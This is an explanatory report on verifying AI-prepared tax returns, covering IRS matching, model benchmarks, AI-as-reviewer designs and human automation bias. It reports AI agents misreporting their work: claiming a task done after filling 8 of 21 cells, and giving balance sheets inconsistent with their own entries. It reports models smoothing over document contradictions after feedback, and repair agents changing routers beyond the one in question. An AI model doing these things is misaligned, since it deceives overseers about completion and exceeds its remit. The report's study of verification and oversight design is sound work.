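**Bank statements** may show pay from a third employer. Mortgage lenders already compare payroll deposits with employers' records, and DAPLab's MortarBench, which tests AI on mortgage files, includes this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three models listed, got 77.1% of the answers exactly right across the whole benchmark. Models missed relevant transactions and included irrelevant ones. DAPLab tested them in conditions similar to pasting a loan file into a chatbot, so an agent designed for the job might do better.

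**The taxpayer's IRS wage and income transcript** is the most direct source. It lists what employers, banks and others have reported to the IRS, and the taxpayer can request it or authorise a preparer to obtain it. The third W-2 should appear there even if the client has lost it. Lenders report student loan interest too, so a transcript with no such report would be a reason to doubt the $800 deduction. But the transcript may be incomplete early in the filing season, when many people file, and it leaves out income that nobody reported, such as cash tips.

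### How the IRS matches returns with third-party reports

The IRS makes the same comparison after filing, in its Automated Underreporter Program. As Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, explains, the program compares each taxpayer's return with reports from employers, banks, brokers and others. If the figures don't match, the IRS may propose a change to the tax, typically in a letter called a CP2000 notice. The IRS gives these figures for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025:

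| Item | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports received from employers, banks and other third parties | 4.47 billion |
| Underreporter cases closed | 987,460 |
| Additional assessments | $5.9 billion |
| Full-time equivalent posts | 1,428 |

That is almost $6,000 per closed case and about 690 cases per post.

The IRS doesn't pursue every mismatch. According to an older edition of the IRS manual, the agency sorted mismatches by type of income and by the likely change in tax, then selected cases to work on. One band for the change in tax ran from $200 to $499.99, which would include the $480 from the missing W-2. TRAC's *IRS Computerized Document Matching Program* reports that in fiscal year 1996, the IRS identified potential discrepancies in 11.6 million returns and reviewed 27.8% of them.

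A taxpayer who hears nothing from the IRS can't conclude that the return was complete, because the IRS doesn't pursue every possible discrepancy. For tax years 2012 to 2015, TIGTA identified 264,346 cases in which gig workers might have underreported payments from nine companies, and the IRS never selected many of them for review. The program's assessments have also fallen. TIGTA put them at $7.84 billion in fiscal year 2013, about a third more than in 2025, even without adjusting for inflation.

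Matching also wouldn't catch every error in the example. The misread digit makes the reported wages too high, so it doesn't look like underreporting, and no W-2 shows whether the taxpayer qualifies as head of household. Under the IRS manual, a contact about a mismatch is not an audit, so resolving the mismatch doesn't mean the IRS has examined the rest of the return.

Matching is also slow. *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct; However, Additional Oversight Is Needed*, an official review, reports that one IRS division closed about 1.3 million cases in fiscal year 2007 on returns for tax year 2005. Those returns were due in April 2006, so the IRS closed the cases roughly six to 17 months after the deadline. These data are old, but a related program appears to have a similar lag now. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS sent 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed returns,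 and most of the notices concerned tax year 2023, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

With that lag, the taxpayer in the example, whose 2024 return was due in April 2025, might not hear about the missing W-2 until 2026. By then, the accounting firm could have finished another filing season with the same gap in its checks. The notice also needs checking against the documents. The official review found that most notices were correct, but some taxpayers agreed to wrong assessments, apparently because the notices were confusing.

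### What a citation to the source can establish

An agent can make all this checking cheaper by attaching a citation to each entry, giving the file, page and box that the figure came from. Besides saving the reviewer a search, citations let software run several checks by itself:

- List the entries that have no citation, such as the $800 deduction.
- List the pages that no entry cites, such as the third W-2.
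- Flag entries that cite the same box or two identical documents.
- Read each cited box again with a different program and flag any disagreement.

The list of entries without citations is a simple form of vouching, and the list of pages that no entry cites is a simple form of tracing. The list of pages has to start from everything the client uploaded, because a list that starts from only the pages the agent recognised as tax documents will omit any W-2 the agent overlooked.

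A working citation shows that a source exists and lets the reviewer inspect it, but it doesn't show that the agent read the source correctly. The $15,494 in the example could link correctly to box 1 of the second W-2, and the reviewer would still have to notice that the figure there is $15,444.

An agent can also enter a correct figure on the wrong line. Box 3 of a W-2 shows wages subject to Social Security tax, and it is often higher than box 1 because many retirement contributions reduce only the wages in box 1. If an agent enters box 3 as taxable wages, the return will be wrong even if the agent copies the number correctly and cites box 3 as the source. A reviewer therefore has to check that the box belongs on that line as well as that the two numbers match.

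For some entries, the document may not support the claim at all. For example, a birth certificate shows the age of the taxpayer's child but not where the child lived, which can affect whether the taxpayer qualifies for head-of-household status.

### How well models read tax documents

Vals AI's *MortgageTax* tests whether models can read tax documents supplied as images. The documents are property-tax certificates from mortgage files, so they differ from the forms used to prepare a Form 1040. Models have to find the tax year, county and parcel number, and calculate the annual amount due. As of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on the 938 test documents, at 72.06%.

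The other 28% include mistakes other than misread figures. A model could read every figure correctly and still get the annual amount due wrong, because it has to compare the current year's tax with the previous year's. If they differ by more than 25%, it has to assume that the owner has paid only some of the instalments and estimate the full amount. In an earlier edition of the test, Vals AI found that the models differed more on this calculation than on finding the year, county and parcel number. It thought handwriting and poor scans probably made those three details hard for all the models to find.

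Newer models have improved surprisingly little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 68.68%, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.29%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it considers the scores saturated. As with TaxEval, faults in the test may explain part of this, and some documents may be illegible. A clean W-2, with its numbered boxes, should be much easier to read than the test's documents, but a blurred photo of one could cause some of the same problems.

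### How well models reconcile documents

Producing consistent accounts from many documents is harder than reading one page. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models the invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers of invented companies, along with some irrelevant documents. The models had to write journal entries, which record how each transaction changes the company's accounts, and cite the documents supporting each entry. They also had to report the final balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes.

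Conventional software then calculated a second balance sheet from each model's own entries. The table shows how often each version was exactly right in 480 cases.

| Model | Balance sheet the model reported | Balance sheet calculated from its entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
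| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

Four of the six models often reported a balance sheet that didn't follow from their own entries. GPT-5 didn't have this problem. Grok-4.3 had it only to a small degree, but it wrote just 40% as many entries as the cases required. A tax agent can avoid this error by leaving the totals to a tax engine. The engine would still need correct entries, though, and no model's entries led to the right balance sheet in more than 54.8% of cases.

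These scores are a poor guide to the best current products. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have come out since. But the models received clean text instead of scans, and the accounting rules left no room for disagreement, so real files would be harder.

Gemini 3 Flash left out 1,033 entries and added 584 that didn't belong, but made only 202 arithmetic errors and chose the wrong account 85 times. A reviewer who only checked its recorded entries against the source documents would have missed the omissions. Adding five irrelevant documents to a file that contained only the necessary evidence reduced the share of correct balance sheets calculated from the entries by 16.7 percentage points, and adding 30 reduced it by 18.3. Removing duplicates and irrelevant pages before an agent starts may therefore be worth the effort.

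Citations were often wrong even when the entries were right. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the correct accounts and amount. The cited documents had to match the answer key exactly, so citing one of two required documents counted as an error. Instructing the model more firmly to cite its sources lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4.

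Tumpati and colleagues also created 230 cases in which the documents contradicted each other and the right response was to report the problem. The six models detected a contradiction in 80% of attempts and identified the correct type in 72%. They almost always detected a conflict between a bank statement's closing balance and its transactions (98%). They did worst when a company reclaimed tax without supporting documents (23%), a problem similar to the $800 deduction in the example.

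Feedback improved the models' balance sheets but made some models worse at noticing contradictions. The researchers showed three of the models how their reported balance sheet differed from the one their entries produced, and let them revise it once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 identified contradictions fell by 52 points, and Qwen's fell by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which was not statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback led the models to make the accounts agree when they should have questioned the documents.

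A tax agent that works through an engine's warnings could make the same mistake. If two documents give different amounts for the same income, the agent might clear the warning by choosing one amount, and the reviewer would see no sign of the conflict. To prevent this, a firm could have the agent list any contradictions between documents before it sees the engine's warnings, and keep that list with the return.

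## Using a second AI as the reviewer

A tax engine or a citation check compares one value with another, so it can't judge whether a landlord's letter supports the claim that a child lived with the taxpayer. Some developers therefore have a second AI model, or the same model with different instructions, check the finished return for errors before a person sees the draft. How much this helps depends largely on whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

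### How the review works

In tax products, the reviewing agent usually checks the return against the client's documents. TaxGPT's review agent reconciles the documents with the prepared return and lists items that might attract an IRS audit. The company projects that a 20-person firm could review five times as many returns. The agents in Thomson Reuters' *AI for tax preparation* also check the inputs against the source documents.

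Magnetic compares the outputs of several models. According to Accounting Today, this gives each value a confidence score that human reviewers and later agents can use. The score is useful if the models make unrelated errors. If one model misreads $15,444 as $15,494 by chance, another will probably read it correctly, and the disagreement lowers the score. But if a crease in the scan makes the second 4 look like a 9, both models may read $15,494, and the wrong figure gets a high score.

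Researchers more often have a model grade the work against a list of criteria, as Vals AI does for Tax Agent Bench. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) used this method for tasks on websites. The grading model received the key points of each task, screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, and classified each attempt as a success or a failure. Its result matched people's judgment on 129 of 150 attempts. It failed 14 attempts that people considered successful and passed seven that they considered failures. Those seven are 4.7% of all attempts, but they must be a larger share of the attempts people considered failures, and that share is what matters to someone relying on the check.

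### Auditing the claim to be done

StructAgent itself is a system for agents that operate desktop software. It treats an agent's claim to be done as a proposal that another part of the system has to approve:

1. A planner chooses the next step.
2. An actor carries it out by clicking, typing or running commands.
3. A verifier looks for evidence that the step worked. Only the verifier can mark it as complete.
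4. When the planner claims that the whole task is done, an auditor checks the result again and can reopen the task.

In one case, the agent had to fill in 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three AI conferences from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done after filling eight. The auditor rejected the claim, the agent continued, and the auditor accepted the spreadsheet once all 21 cells were full. A model working without StructAgent left 19 cells blank and pasted a search query into another.

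Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the model working alone also lacked StructAgent's planner and verifier, so we can't attribute the better result to the auditor alone. Counting empty cells is also easy. The tax equivalent would be an auditor that rejects a return because three of the client's documents have no matching entry. Noticing that a filled cell contains the wrong city is harder, and by default the auditor runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

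A larger test gives a better idea of how reliable the final check is. Wu and colleagues took 354 attempts at desktop tasks and compared two verifiers with the benchmark's own scoring program. A verifier that saw only screenshots accepted 67% of the tasks that were really complete. One that could also inspect files, spreadsheet cells and other stored data accepted 81%. This share is called recall. Precision is the share of accepted tasks that were really complete, and it follows from recall and the published F1 score, which combines the two:

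precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.76 × 0.81 ÷ (1.62 − 0.76) ≈ 0.72

About 28% of the tasks the better verifier accepted had therefore failed. Wu and colleagues also examined 83 failed attempts and found that the verifier was the main cause of 30% of them. It sometimes accepted weak evidence and sometimes missed that a later action had undone earlier work.

### The arithmetic of two checks

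Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 returns, and 100 of them contain one error each. If a reviewer finds 80% of the errors and someone corrects every error it finds, 20 returns are still wrong.

This calculation assumes every error is equally easy for the reviewer to find. But the two models may share a misunderstanding, such as believing that a parent can file as head of household when the child lived mostly somewhere else. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors come from shared misunderstandings and the reviewer finds none of them. It finds 56 of the other 70, so 14 + 30 = 44 wrong returns remain, more than twice as many as in the earlier calculation.

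In general, if E is the number of errors, s the share that comes from shared misunderstandings, and d the reviewer's detection rate for the rest:

errors left = E × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)]

The formula is useful for comparing ways to improve the review:

| Review of 100 wrong returns | Wrong returns left |
|---|---|
| 30% shared errors, 80% detection of the rest | 44 |
| The same reviewer, improved to 90% detection | 37 |
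| Two reviewers with 80% detection and the same shared misunderstandings | About 33 |
| One reviewer with 80% detection but only 10% shared errors | 28 |

The first three rows can't fall below 30, however good the reviewers become at finding the other errors. In this example, replacing the reviewer with one less similar to the preparing agent catches more errors than adding a second reviewer of the same kind. The second row assumes better detection only of errors that aren't shared, and the third assumes, optimistically, that the two reviewers miss those errors independently.

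Reviewers also raise false alarms. If the reviewer flags 5% of the 900 correct returns, it sends back 45 needlessly. It also flags the 56 with real errors, so a little over half of the 101 flagged returns contain errors. At 15 minutes each, clearing the false alarms would take about 11 hours, which is probably worth it to find 56 errors.

As the preparing agent improves, a larger share of the reviewer's flags are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 returns are wrong, the same reviewer finds about 11 of them and also flags 49 correct returns. Fewer than one flag in five is right, and staff who learn that most flags are false may stop checking them carefully.

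### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

The 30% in this example is invented, and the studies below don't establish the real figure for tax returns. They do show that two models can fail on the same cases, and that a model can be nearly useless as a reviewer because it flags everything.

#### Defects that both models accepted

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies agents that change the settings of computer networks. After each change, the paper's system collects a file of evidence that the network now works as intended, and a model assesses the file.

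The researchers started with six sound evidence files and made four defective versions of each. One contained an outdated snapshot. Another attributed an output to a command outside the agreed list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a summary as raw device output. Some of these defects have close equivalents in tax work, such as last year's W-2 in this year's file or an agent-written summary that looks like a document from the client.

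Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each assessed every file three times. Both accepted all 30 files every time, including the 24 defective ones, so asking the same model for another opinion would not have helped. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound files and rejected the 24 defective ones.

The comparison favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them for these four defects. The checker might have missed a fifth kind. The 24 defective files also come from only six tasks, both models are from OpenAI, and a larger model might have done better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules should check for known, precisely defined defects, and they say the benefit of their AI verifier is unproven.

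#### Correct accounts that models flagged as wrong

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell correct financial statements from incorrect ones. Panda took published accounts from 43 large US companies and made 62 incorrect versions by changing one figure in each. Panda gave the models a checklist of relationships to examine and compared their performance with that of fixed rules.

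| Reviewer | Incorrect statements flagged | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

The seven models in one row came from four companies, and all of them flagged every statement they saw. A majority vote among them would not have shown an accounting firm which statements were wrong. Being newer didn't help either, since Claude Sonnet 4 is older than several of the seven.

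Panda found that in 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model had calculated a real difference but mistook it for an error. For example, it added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement didn't list the other current assets. An AI tax reviewer could make the same mistake with line 1a of Form 1040. If its checklist requires it to compare that line with the total of box 1 on all W-2s, it may flag a correct return when the form's instructions exclude some of that amount.

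Panda's checklist probably caused part of the problem, because it listed simplified relationships that hold only when a statement shows every item. The false-alarm rates may be much lower with better instructions. One of the seven models, MiniMax M2.5, still flagged everything under two other prompts, but Panda didn't try those prompts on the other six.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs correcting because some of the changed figures had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. A model could spot these without checking the accounts. After Panda rounded the figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. The test included only 43 correct statements, so the model's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

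The identical verdicts show that models from different companies can share a bias towards flagging, but not how often they would overlook the same error. The Tax Agent Bench question about New York tax credits is better evidence of that, because 11 of the 18 models made the same mistake on it. If one of those 11 had prepared the answer and the reviewer had been picked at random from the other 17 models, the chance of picking one that had made the same mistake would have been 10 in 17, or 59%. The reviewer might still have noticed the mistake in another model's answer, and the 59% comes from a single question that Vals AI made public, so it can't be used to estimate the average across questions.

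### What AI review is good at

A second model can read every page of every file at any hour, as carefully at the end of the filing season as at the start. It is also cheap. The models that Panda used through their providers' standard interfaces cost about $1 to $5 for 108 sets of accounts, or one to five cents a set. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* reports that experts need about four hours to review just the tables in a company's annual report.

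Models also find errors that careful people have missed. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), the study behind Kensho's article, tested models on long technical documents into which experts had inserted contradictions. GPT-5, the best model in the study, found 64% of them. It also made 196 suggestions about the original text of 50 research papers, and the researchers judged that 136 of these were real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. That is an average of almost three real errors and slightly more than one false alarm per paper.

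GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may well find more than 64%. But the study tested contradictions, which a reader can find by comparing two passages in the same document. A tax file can contain such errors, as when a client's note mentions moving out in March but the return claims a home office for the whole year. If the client never supplied a W-2, however, the omission creates no contradiction for a reviewer to find.

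How a firm sets up the review affects which errors the second model can catch. Using a different model from the first agent's should reduce shared misunderstandings, although the New York question suggests some will remain. Giving the reviewer its own access to the client's files may matter more for catching data entry errors, because totals calculated from a misread figure will be consistent with it. The reviewer should read each box without seeing the first agent's answer, so that the first reading can't influence the second.

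Specific questions also help, because a reviewer can answer "Is this return correct?" without opening any documents. For head-of-household status, a better instruction would be "List every document that shows where the child slept in 2024, and quote the dates." StructAgent similarly instructs its verifier not to approve a step unless it can quote evidence for every requirement. Specific questions can still mislead a reviewer, however. Those in Panda's checklist were oversimplified and encouraged false alarms.

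Asking for a quotation also makes the reviewer's objections easier to check. *AuditBench*, another test with errors planted in financial statements, found that models had trouble explaining the errors they detected and citing the relevant accounting standard. A person who receives a flag that reads only "wages may be inconsistent" has to redo most of the work.

### Which errors to give to rules and which to a model

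If a firm can state a check exactly, it should write the check as a rule. A rule costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and won't repeat a language model's misunderstandings unless a model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues also tested 27 files that contained evidence from the wrong router, substituted records or outdated evidence. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while rules about origin and date rejected them all. A tax firm could use similar rules to reject a W-2 for the wrong year or a supporting document that the agent itself created.

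Rule-based checks are reliable only if the rules always hold. Panda's 15 rules raised no false alarms but missed almost half the errors. With 30 rules, including some that hold only when a statement lists every item, the checker found every error but also flagged every correct statement. An AI model is more useful when the right conclusion depends on what a document means or on facts scattered across several documents.

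For the errors in the running example and a few related ones, the work could divide like this:

| Possible error | Who or what should check it |
|---|---|
| $3 error from using percentage rates | Tax engine |
| Entry with no document, page with no entry, duplicate W-2, wrong year | Rules |
| Misread digit | A second model rereads the box, and a rule compares the figures |
| Correct figure on the wrong line | Rules for standard forms, a model for unusual documents |
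| Client's note that conflicts with an entry | Model |
| Unsupported head-of-household claim | A model collects the evidence, and a person decides |
| W-2 that the client never supplied | IRS transcript, last year's return or a question to the client |

Where a rule-based check and a model's review both apply, the model should not be able to override the rule. Zhang and colleagues' system accepts a result only if every rule passes and the model also approves. StructAgent combines the two more closely. Its verifier can choose a test from an approved list, such as reading a particular spreadsheet cell, and a program then runs the test. If the result is definite, it replaces the model's judgement. An AI tax reviewer could likewise have a program add up all the dividend entries instead of estimating the total itself. Because some rules will be wrong, a person still needs a way to override them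 and record why.

Corrections need checking too. When Zhang and colleagues let agents repair faulty networks, the repairs succeeded in all nine trials, but the agents sent commands to all three routers each time, when only one was known to need repair. An agent asked about one entry in a tax return may also change entries that nobody questioned. After any change, Zhang and colleagues' system treats all earlier evidence as out of date and collects it again. A tax firm could do the same by cancelling the reviewer's approval whenever an entry changes, running all the checks again, and listing every difference between the two versions.

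## Human review: what to check and what reviewers miss

After the automatic checks, a person usually reviews the draft return and decides whether to file it. The value of this review depends on which returns the reviewer opens and how many of the remaining errors they notice. Developers can also learn from reviewers' corrections. A detailed example is Tax AI, the system that OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for the Crete network of accounting firms.

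### The Tax AI pilot

Data entry alone can take eight hours for a return of medium or high complexity. Srinivasan and colleagues report that Tax AI saved practitioners about a third of their preparation time on 7,000 returns and increased throughput by about 50%. These are probably the same gain measured in two ways, since someone who needs two-thirds of the time for each return can complete 1.5 times as many.

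At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Within six weeks, 86% did, and the system moved on to more complicated returns as the season progressed. The 75% threshold is low, though, because a return with 40 fields can meet it with ten of them wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues also report accuracy of "up to 97%", which is the best result rather than a typical one.

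The developers used practitioners' corrections to improve the system in three steps:

1. The system compares its draft with the filed return and lists every field that differs.
2. It groups similar differences to separate real failures from noise. A practitioner may change a figure because the agent misread it, but also out of personal preference. The tax software may also have carried a value forward from last year's return.
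3. After people have reviewed a repeated failure, it becomes a test with source files and expected entries.

For example, Tax AI might keep leaving out the number of days an owner rented out a property at a fair price, while practitioners keep filling it in. The developers turn those returns into a test. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then looks for the cause, proposes a change to the software, and runs the new test along with older ones to check whether the change breaks anything else. An engineer reviews the result. On rental properties, Tax AI took about six weeks to reach 90% precision (the share of its entries that were right) and 90% recall (the share of the required entries that it found).

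All these figures come from the developers, who use the filed return as the benchmark, so an error the practitioner missed counts as a correct entry. Suppose 10 of a draft's 100 entries are wrong. If the practitioner corrects all 10, the measured accuracy is 90%. If the practitioner corrects only 3, the draft matches the filed return on 97 entries, and the measured accuracy is 97%.

Careless review would thus make the agent look better than it is. It probably doesn't explain the large gain in the first six weeks, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points near the top of the scale. An error that reviewers miss can also end up in a test as the expected answer.

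### Three ways to assign reviews

Many other AI systems also depend on people to check their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. An accounting firm can organise this work in three ways:

| Design | What people review | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every return | The agent is new, or errors are common or expensive |
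| Flagged review | Returns that software or a second AI considers doubtful | There are too many returns to review, and the flags find most of the errors |
| Random sample | Returns chosen by chance | The firm wants to know how often returns are wrong |

A random sample protects few clients directly, because most returns are not in it. Its main purpose is to help the firm decide how much other review it needs.

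For a single return, a review is worthwhile if:

probability of an error × loss from the error × detection rate > cost of the review

The detection rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds, and the rule assumes that someone then corrects them. The table applies the rule to two invented returns, with a 30-minute review by someone who earns $60 an hour.

| | Two W-2s and the standard deduction | Rental property and home office |
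|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 3% | 30% |
| Average loss | $400 | $1,500 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 60% |
| Expected benefit of review | $8.40 | $270 |
| Cost of review | $30 | $30 |

The second return clearly needs a review. The first doesn't justify the full 30 minutes, but a shorter check may still be worth the cost. If someone can compare the W-2s with the entries in five minutes and find half the errors, the check costs $5 and has an expected benefit of $6.

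The rule also applies to a second review, which costs $30. After the first review, the rental return still has a 12% chance of containing an error. The second review is worth $108 if the reviewer would find 60% of the remaining errors, but only $18 if those errors are ones that people generally overlook and the reviewer would find just 10% of them.

The loss has to include the client's costs as well as the firm's, or the rule will favour skipping reviews at the client's expense. The reviewer's legal duties may also require more checking than the rule does.

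### What a random sample can establish

To use this rule, a firm needs to know how often its agent's returns are wrong, and it can estimate this from a random sample. If a share p of all returns is wrong, the chance of finding no wrong returns in a random sample of n is:

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of returns contain errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A firm that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

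| Returns sampled, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Finding one wrong return among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60% of the wrong returns, the limit for 300 returns rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Reviewers should therefore work from the source documents before looking at the draft, and ask the client about any that are missing. At two hours a return, checking 300 would take 600 hours, so a small firm might settle for 60 returns and a limit of 5%.

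The result applies only to the version of the agent that prepared those returns. A sample of February returns may be a poor guide to April returns if the developer keeps changing the software, as Tax AI's developers did. A low error rate also does not rule out large losses, because a few wrong returns could contain very large errors.

### Why flagged review needs a random sample too

Reviewers who open only flagged returns can't tell how many errors the flags miss. Suppose a second AI flags 100 of 1,000 returns, and reviewers find errors in 80 of those 100. The other 900 returns could still include 20 wrong ones or 120. In a random sample of 150 unflagged returns, reviewers would expect to find about three wrong returns in the first case and 20 in the second.

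*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of checking cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and counts how many jurisdictions reach a target for payment errors under each. In the first, people review only the cases an AI has flagged. In the second, they also carry out some ordinary reviews, which can include unflagged cases.

| Assumption about the AI | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases and ordinary review |
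|---|---|---|
| It finds fewer of the errors it can detect | 17 | 25 |
| It finds all the errors it can detect | 21 | 27 |

Better detection helps, but the AI can't detect some kinds of error, however well it finds the others. Ordinary review can find some of these. The same problem arises in tax preparation if the AI can't tell that the client never supplied a W-2. How well reviewers correct errors matters about as much as how well the AI detects them. In the simulation, when reviewers correct 100% of the real errors flagged instead of 60%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target rises from 17 to 21 with flagged review and from 24 to 27 with the combination, though the exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

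A firm choosing between agents should also consider how well it can identify each one's doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 1,000 returns, that would be a difference of 96 reviews.

Reviewers may make less effort when they see that the AI is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this effect in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. A firm that mixes unflagged returns into the review queue should therefore not tell reviewers which ones those are.

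### How often reviewers accept wrong work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. The most relevant field evidence comes from Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms using AI-based accounting software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. Most had probably heard that AI makes mistakes, since 62% of those surveyed worried about errors.

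Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. The researchers, as quoted by CFO Dive, are more cautious, writing that less experienced accountants "may" do this or may use the AI too little.

People who rely too much on wrong suggestions can still get better results overall, because most suggestions may be right. In Choi and Xie's pilot experiment, participants randomly assigned to work with AI categorised accounts faster and more accurately than those without it, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). The researchers also planned a larger experiment with about 300 accountants that would measure errors, but its entry in the trial registry, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), lists no results.

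#### Teachers and radiologists

Experiments with other professionals show more clearly what happens when the AI is wrong. For *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were right, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the score and others that an AI system had.

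When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair score if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if it was labeled as AI. The researchers report a 22% larger gap for AI, based on a regression estimate, while the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Even when they thought the score came from a colleague, teachers left much of the error uncorrected, although they could have found the fair score by counting the right answers.

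In one study, radiologists made many more errors when they were given wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

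| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Reading a mammogram often requires difficult judgement, so these figures are probably more relevant to decisions such as home-office use than to comparing a wage entry with a W-2.

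#### Finished work that passes the automatic checks

The closest parallel to a draft tax return with no remaining warnings comes from a software study. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

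Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review finds more errors. A firm could still reasonably look into very short reviews, but it would learn little from a reviewer's confidence. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and mostly had intermediate programming skills, so professional reviewers might do better.

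#### Professionals who trust AI too little

Reviewers can also give good AI-based advice too little weight. In two experiments reported by Gies Business (2026), some auditors discounted such advice from specialists because it threatened their sense of having adequate AI skills. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the highly experienced auditors in these experiments generally ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills.

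A tax reviewer who trusts the agent too little would make unnecessary checks and might replace correct entries with wrong ones. A general instruction to trust the agent less could therefore make some reviewers worse. Reviewers need to know which kinds of entry the agent usually gets right and which it gets wrong.

### When errors become rare

People monitoring for a signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they monitor, according to human-factors research cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Tax reviewers could therefore miss errors more often as agents improve and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on people's capacity to supervise AI, argues that checking very accurate work can become more expensive for this reason. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant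 rises as the AI improves.

Neither paper measures how much detection falls among tax reviewers, so the figures in this example are invented:

| | Earlier agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 10% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong returns after review | 4% | 1.4% |
| Expected benefit of review if an error costs $500 | $30 | $3 |

Clients are better off with the second agent even though its reviewers find a smaller share of the errors. With a 2% error rate, no more than 2% of returns can be wrong after review unless the reviewers add errors of their own. A smaller improvement in the agent could lead to a worse result. If the error rate fell only to 5% and detection fell to 10%, 4.5% of returns would be wrong after review.

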